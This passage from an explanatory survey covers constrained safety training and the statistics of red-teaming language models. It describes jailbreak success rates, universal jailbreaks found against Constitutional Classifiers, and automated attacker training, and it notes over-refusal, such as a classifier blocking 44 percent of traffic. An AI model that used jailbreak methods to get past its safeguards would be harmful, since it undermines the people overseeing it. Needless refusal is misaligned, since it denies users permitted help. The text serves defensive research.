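On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF brought the average cost far below zero but still left more than 9 percent of answers unsafe, so safe answers did offset harmful ones in the average. RePO did better on both models. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the max(cost, 0) rule, which prevents this offsetting, but RePO's penalty weight on harm also never falls, which may explain part of the gain. A limit on every answer also depends on how well the cost model measures harm, and GPT-4, judging a largely different set of prompts, rated 28 percent of RePO's answers on Alpaca-7B unsafe.

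RePO also still averages the costs of harmful answers, so nine answers with a cost of +1 count the same as one with a cost of +9, and enough helpfulness can outweigh either. It does prevent extra safety on some answers from offsetting harm on others.

Greater statistical confidence in the average doesn't stop safe answers from offsetting harmful ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains against a pessimistic version of the cost limit, then tests whether the model meets the real one. This guards against misjudging the average from a small sample. But the policy with 90 safe and 10 harmful answers would still meet the limit, however precisely the developer measured its average.

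### A separate limit for each prompt

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each training example its own penalty weight, which rises for as long as that example breaks its limit. This is like letting an adversary choose a separate weight for each prompt, whereas a limit on the average makes it use one weight for all of them.

A model under strict limits on harm can meet them by refusing everything. To prevent this, Hounie and colleagues require their model to refuse each harmful prompt with at least a set probability and each harmless prompt with at most a set probability. Within these limits, the model stays as close as possible to a helpful reference model.

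In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the worst 5 percent of violations averaged 0.09 with separate limits and 0.31 with an average limit. Tightening the average limit may not close such a gap. When Hounie and colleagues tried it on ranking search passages, the largest violations stayed about the same size.

The model with separate limits refused all the harmful test prompts, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5 percent. Methods with average limits reached the same refusal rate, but their win rate fell by 9 percent. Needless refusals lower the win rate, but any other loss of quality does too, which makes this result only indirect evidence about needless refusals.

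Strict limits on each example are also sensitive to labelling errors. If someone has labelled a harmless chemistry question as harmful, the model can still answer it and meet an average limit, but a separate limit on that question forces the model to refuse. Hounie and colleagues therefore let training loosen individual limits, with a penalty of β times the square of the amount loosened. The table shows the trade-off, including the KL divergence from the helpful reference on ordinary instructions.

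| Limit | Harmless answers (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Average, first setting | 53 | 0.37 |
| Average, second setting | 78 | 5 |
| Each prompt | 96 | 0.20 |
| Each prompt, loosened (β = 20) | 77 | 0.12 |
| Each prompt, loosened (β = 10) | 60 | 0.087 |

Separate limits did better than average limits on both measures, which is surprising because they are stricter. Hounie and colleagues explain that a single penalty has to be high enough for the hardest prompts, so it pushes the easy ones further than necessary. The second average setting also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 30 points. The models are small, and the limits apply to training examples, so the results on new prompts are encouraging but not guaranteed.

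### Limits on the worst few percent

Many developers will want something between a limit on the average and a limit on every answer. They can limit the share of answers that are harmful, or the average harm score of the worst 5 percent, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). In the next table, the average limit and the worst-5-percent limit are both zero.

| Costs of 100 answers | Average | At most 5% above zero | Worst 5% | Every answer |
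|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 at −1, 10 at +9 | Met | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| 96 at −1, 4 at +90 | Broken | Met | Broken | Broken |
| 99 at −3, 1 at +9 | Met | Met | Met | Broken |

A limit on the share of harmful answers ignores how bad they are, so it allows four disasters. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) raises this objection to limits based on a single quantile and prefers CVaR, which also counts severity. But CVaR is still an average, so very safe answers can make up for a harmful one. In the last row, the five worst answers have costs of 9, −3, −3, −3 and −3, which average −0.6. Replacing each cost with max(cost, 0) would prevent this.

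Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the share of safety examples on which fine-tuning makes a model noticeably worse. They prove that a limit on the average worsening can't replace this one, even when improvements on some examples don't offset harm on others. If the average is capped at 1, almost 20 percent of examples can still worsen by more than 5.

Gradient descent can't optimize a simple count of failures, so training uses a smoother upper bound on that count. In the main experiments, at most 5 percent of examples may worsen by more than 0.1. With the chosen settings, the bound becomes a limit of 0.005 on the average worsening, with improvements counted as zero. The method itself therefore limits an average, and it controls the share of examples that worsen by more than 0.1 only because that limit is so low.

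The constrained method was tested by fine-tuning models on data in which half the examples were harmful. When a small Qwen model learned grade-school math this way, ordinary training raised its share of harmful answers from 35.0 to 63.7 percent, while the constrained method kept it at 36.0. However, math accuracy reached only 26.7 percent with the constrained method, compared with 63.3 percent with ordinary training. On a sentiment task, the two methods' accuracy differed by less than 2 points. A limit on worsening also leaves existing problems in place. The Llama model gave harmful answers to 78.6 percent of the test prompts before this fine-tuning and to 77.6 percent after constrained training on the sentiment task.

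*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares a policy's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference policy. The method sorts each policy's costs from lowest to highest, measures the improvement at each position, and can give the highest costs more weight. A version that counts only the highest costs, as CVaR does, produced 97 percent safe answers, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF, but its average cost was higher and the reward model usually scored Safe RLHF's answers higher. A version with exponentially increasing weights produced 96 percent safe answers and was about as helpful as Safe RLHF, so giving more weight to the highest costs need not make answers much less helpful.

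The training constraint used by Chittepu and colleagues adds up the improvements and ignores the positions where costs got worse. With equal weights and a required improvement of 10, a policy could meet the constraint by lowering 90 of 100 costs by 12 each, an average of 10.8 over all 100 answers, even if it raised the ten highest costs by any amount. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if these increases disappear, and say that they typically do by the end of training.

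The result also depends on whether the worst answers are selected within each prompt or across all prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objective that selects them within each prompt. Suppose 5 of 100 prompts always get answers with a harm score of +9, and the other 95 always get −1. Averaging each prompt's worst scores gives −0.5, which meets a limit of zero. Pooling all the answers before taking the worst 5 percent gives +9. Pooling protects users whose questions the model always answers badly, but a small batch may contain none of those questions, in which case the estimate understates the harm.

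## What the choice means for red-teaming

A limit on harmful answers protects users only if testers can find the answers that break it. In red-teaming, people or programs search for these answers by trying to make a system misbehave under controlled conditions, so that its developer can fix the weaknesses before someone exploits them. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse.

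How much freedom the adversary should have depends on the attacker it represents. An attacker who wants one answer can tailor the attack to one question, but an attacker who needs answers to a long series of questions would rather have an attack that keeps working when the question changes.

### One attack or many

Let s(q, a) be 1 if attack a gets a harmful answer to request q, and 0 if it doesn't. A red team can report any of these failure rates:

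- **Best attack for each request:** average over all requests q of [ max over a of s(q, a) ]
- **One attack for a fixed list:** max over a of [ average of s(q, a) over the requests on the list ]
- **One attack for everything:** max over a of [ average over all requests q of s(q, a) ]

They correspond to the per-example, batch and global adversaries, except that the tester chooses the list instead of drawing it at random.

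Suppose a red team has ten requests and five attacks, and each attack breaks a different two of the ten.

| Test | Failure rate | Attacker it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack for each request | 100% | Has all five attacks and can try each one |
| One attack for a list of four requests | 25% or 50%, depending on the list | Needs four particular answers and has one attack |
| One attack for all ten requests | 20% | Copies one published attack and uses it for everything |

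Either of the extreme figures can stay the same even when the developer makes progress. If the developer blocks one of the five attacks, the per-request rate falls to 80 percent, but the best single attack still breaks 20 percent of requests. If there had also been a sixth attack that broke all ten requests, blocking it would cut the best single attack's rate from 100 to 20 percent but leave the per-request rate at 100 percent.

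The 20 percent figure is reassuring only if attacks are hard to collect. An attacker who has all five but doesn't know which one works on a given request needs three tries on average to find it.

### Repeated tries

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

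1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, a developer who runs 10,000 tries has about a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. A developer who stops after 1,000 tries has about a 90 percent chance of seeing none.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that the usual attack success rate counts the requests an attack breaks rather than the harmful responses it gets, so it rises with the number of tries even if the attack gets no better. They sent 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, an open model from 2023. None counted as a success with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request, a language model acting as judge counted half of the requests as broken.

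A cruder judge that checked only for refusal phrases counted all 50 as broken, although some of the responses were incoherent or off topic. Repeated tries also make false positives more likely, because the judge may wrongly flag any of the extra harmless responses.

The formula also assumes that the tries are independent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that near-duplicate prompts, independent variations and attacks that adapt to earlier failures give different curves, so a success rate depends on the attack generator and the judge as well as the model.

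Even when tries are independent, the average failure rate is not enough to predict how many requests an attacker will break by repeating them. Suppose each of ten requests fails 1 percent of the time. An attacker who tries each one 100 times can expect to break about 63 percent of them. If one request fails 10 percent of the time and the others never do, the average is still 1 percent, but the attacker can never break more than that one request.

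### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer cannot send a model a billion test queries before release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the risk from a few hundred or a thousand queries. For each query, they measure the probability of a harmful output, which can be above zero even if every sampled answer was safe. They then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the maximum among many more queries of the same kind.

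The prediction comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. Let p(n) be the probability level that only one query in n reaches. The method fits a straight line between log n and −log(−log p(n)), so −log p(n) shrinks by the same factor whenever n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 reaches a probability of 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and shrinking it by a third twice more gives a forecast that one query in 100,000 reaches 10^(−1.78), or about 1 in 60.

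Jones and colleagues use such forecasts to estimate several kinds of risk. The probability that the single worst query produces harm matters most if an attacker can find and reuse that query. For a model with many users, it matters more how likely at least one of n different queries is to produce harm when each is answered once. This chance can be high even if no single query is very dangerous.

Tests of the method used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information on two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. The method forecast the worst probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from a sample of at most 1,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they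 would lead a developer to release a model too early.

But some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. Most of the tests measured the probability of one harmful text, which is easy to compute, rather than of all harmful answers. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method's predictions of when the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75 percent of cases.

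Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast what happens with more tries at the same requests instead of more requests. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large numbers of tries, this gives

share unbroken after N tries ≈ share unbroken after n tries × (n/N)^α.

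When many requests have success probabilities close to zero, α is low and the attacker gains slowly from repeated tries. If 40 percent of requests remain unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 16 percent will remain unbroken after 1,000. Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for their baseline. They also found an attack that did worse than another on a single try but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a developer who ranks attacks by single tries may block the wrong one first.

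Both methods assume that future queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt, and they acknowledge that real ones may. A red team that searches directly for the worst query avoids this assumption, but it may miss that query or find one so peculiar that it would never come up in practice.

### Consistency without an attacker

Repetition also matters when nobody is attacking. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The test has 136 families of four prompts, and each family consists of a question and three close variants. A model answers each prompt four times and passes a family only if all 16 answers are right. If a model passes, even an adversary that could pick the worst of the 16 answers would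 get a correct one.

The five leading models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try, but they passed only 86 percent of families on average. When a model needed just one correct answer out of the 16, all five scored 100 percent.

The next table compares three of the 18 models with what would happen if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong.

| Model | One answer right (%) | Four answers to one prompt right (%) | All 16 right (%) | All 16, if independent (%) |
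|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 | 70 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 | 23 |

Asking the same question four times reveals few new failures, because a model that gets a prompt right once usually gets it right again. Changing the question slightly reveals many more. For Gemini 4 Carbon, repetition lowers the score by less than 2 points, and requiring the model to pass all four versions in a family lowers it by another 13. Failures on different versions are nearly independent. If they were fully independent, the model would pass 77.4 percent of families instead of 80.5. A tester with a limited number of tries should therefore use most of them on variants.

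These rates do not describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had made at least one of several earlier models fail, though most of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting prompts. They also have no matching figure for people, who answered the original questions only once each and got 91 percent right. But comparing single tries with consistent success doesn't require typical prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra were 6.6 points apart on single tries and 29.4 points apart when every answer had to be right. A developer choosing a model for a task with many steps would care more about the larger gap.

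### Defences against universal jailbreaks

To stop the best attack on every request, a developer has to block every attack that works on any request. A more modest goal is to ensure that no single attack works on most requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) takes this approach for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines a universal jailbreak as a strategy that reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of queries in a domain.

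Their argument depends on the fact that making such a weapon takes many steps and a non-expert can't check whether the instructions for each step are right. If an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, and the chances are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6 percent. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because its successes are not independent across steps.

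The defence consists of classifiers, models that read a conversation and block it if it looks harmful. They learn from synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a list of rules on what to allow and forbid. For the main test, Sharma and colleagues gave red-teamers ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that made the model answer them all. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model would give. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none of their 113 reports showed a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions.

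The same results look much worse when the attacker can change the attack for each question. Four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, so the participants together broke all ten, for a per-request failure rate of 100 percent, as in the example with five attacks. Sharma and colleagues recognize that people can combine jailbreaks, so they also pooled each participant's reports. No participant got answers to more than six questions under a stricter standard that required full detail. The half-detail results may exaggerate the danger, because some of the best reports earned points with long answers that contained little useful information.

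The tested system was also too cautious for ordinary use, because it refused about 44 percent of traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7 percent more compute. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86 to 4.4 percent.

People did better than the automated tests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of the 339 participants got answers to all eight. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one. The other two succeeded without one, so a test that counted only universal jailbreaks would have missed them. The challenge was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automated grader told participants when an answer was good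 enough.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which checks prompts and answers together. The older system checked them separately, so attackers could make each look harmless on its own. In the new system, a low-compute probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to a stronger classifier. Red-teamers again had eight questions, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of them in at least half the detail.

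| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073 |
| Prompt and answer checked together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

No red-teamer in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours, and Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1 percent to computation. Its refusal rate was 0.05 percent, compared with 0.073 percent for Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design. The drop looks larger in their comparison because they use the 2025 figure of 0.38 percent.

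The vulnerability counts are also small. With one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the older design's rate. The result also depends on who does the testing. Testers in the programme found no universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but outside experts found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

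Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Computer Weekly reports that the time its experts needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. Since a determined expert can still succeed, the hours or queries needed to find an attack are a better measure of these defences than whether an attack exists.

### Training against separate and shared attacks

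Developers can also make the model itself harder to attack through adversarial training, in which they look for inputs that make it misbehave and train it to respond safely to them. *PRM-Free Security Alignment of Large Models via Red Teaming and Adversarial Training* (2025) lists the main difficulties as extra computation, less useful answers and loss of what the model learned earlier.

A common version of adversarial training takes each training example separately and looks for the most damaging small change to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. This protects the model against inputs close to the training examples, but a real attacker may write something far from all of them. According to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026), models trained this way still fail when someone rewrites a harmful request, because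 the training set covers too little of what people might write.

Enlarging the perturbation is a poor way to cover rewritten versions of a harmful request. Suppose the training covers everything within a distance of 0.1 of a harmful request, while a rewritten version lies at 0.5 and a harmless question at 0.4. A radius of 0.5 would cover the rewritten version but also teach the model to refuse the harmless question. Adding the rewritten version to the training data, with its own radius of 0.1, can avoid this.

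Hu and colleagues' method, Distributional Adversarial Training, adds examples of this kind. A second language model generates varied and realistic prompt-response pairs, which are then perturbed during training as before. Hu and colleagues report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods. Each generated example can still receive its own perturbation, so despite its name, the method does not use a global adversary, which would apply one attack to every request. The improvement comes from covering more of the distribution.

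Training against a shared attack addresses a different weakness. Mummadi and colleagues did this for images. Sharma and colleagues do something similar for text, using some training data from attack templates that a language model writes and then fills with different requests. A classifier trained on one template with many requests can learn to recognize the template itself. It should then block the template on new requests too, whereas a defence trained on separate perturbations may have to learn each combination of attack and request.

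Sharma and colleagues found that adding more kinds of transformation to the training data generally made classifiers more robust. This supports training on varied attacks, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of sharing each attack across requests. Until that benefit is measured separately, red teams can use shared templates against attacks that people copy from one another, and wide coverage with separate perturbations against attacks that people write themselves.

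### Automated attackers that repeat themselves

Much red-teaming now relies on language models trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks. The simplest reward is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure. If the attacker uses attack a with probability pₐ and that attack succeeds at rate rₐ, its average reward is the sum of pₐ × rₐ over all attacks. The attacker maximizes this by always using the attack with the highest success rate. An attack that succeeds 30 percent of the time will therefore replace one that succeeds 28 percent of the time, even if the two work on entirely different requests.

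In the example with five equally good attacks, every mixture of them has the same 20 percent success rate, so the reward gives the attacker no reason to keep all five. It can end up using only an attack that happened to succeed early in training, and the red team would then know of two broken requests out of ten. An attacker that sees each request could in principle learn which attack works on that request, but only if it keeps trying attacks it rarely uses for long enough to find out.

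*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) follows this narrowing during training and attributes it to the reward. When the defender is trained at the same time, an attack stops earning reward once the defender has learned to block it. This delayed the narrowing, but by the 24th round the runs with and without a changing defender had converged.

A better objective would reward the attacker for a set of attacks that work well together. For a set S of k attacks, the red team could maximize

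average over requests q of [ max over a in S of s(q, a) ].

When k = 1, this is the success rate of a single attack used on every request. When S contains every attack, it is the success rate when the best attack is chosen for each request. In the example, the rate rises by 20 percentage points with each added attack, from 20 percent at k = 1 to 100 percent at k = 5. An attack raises the rate only if it breaks requests that no other attack in the set can break.

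Most diversity objectives approximate this by rewarding attacks for being different. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) have a language model generate many different attack goals, then train an attacker to achieve them, with extra reward for attacks unlike its earlier ones. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) instead rewards low similarity to a set of reference attacks. This slightly reduced success on the kinds of task used in training but raised it on other kinds, which is worthwhile for a red team looking for unfamiliar weaknesses. With some settings, however, the diversity reward made training collapse.

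Attacks with different wording can still use the same strategy. *PIPETTE* (2026), which studies attacks on AI agents, found that attackers could satisfy diversity terms by rewording a few strategies, while their estimated coverage of unseen attacks stopped growing. Its method keeps a dictionary of known strategies and rewards attacks that the dictionary covers poorly. The dictionary changes as the attacker succeeds, because with a fixed one the attacker could keep earning the reward for the same discovery.

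*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the distribution of attacks alongside their success rate. Otherwise, when an automated attacker succeeds less often, developers can't tell whether the model has become safer or the attacker has settled on an attack that the model now blocks.
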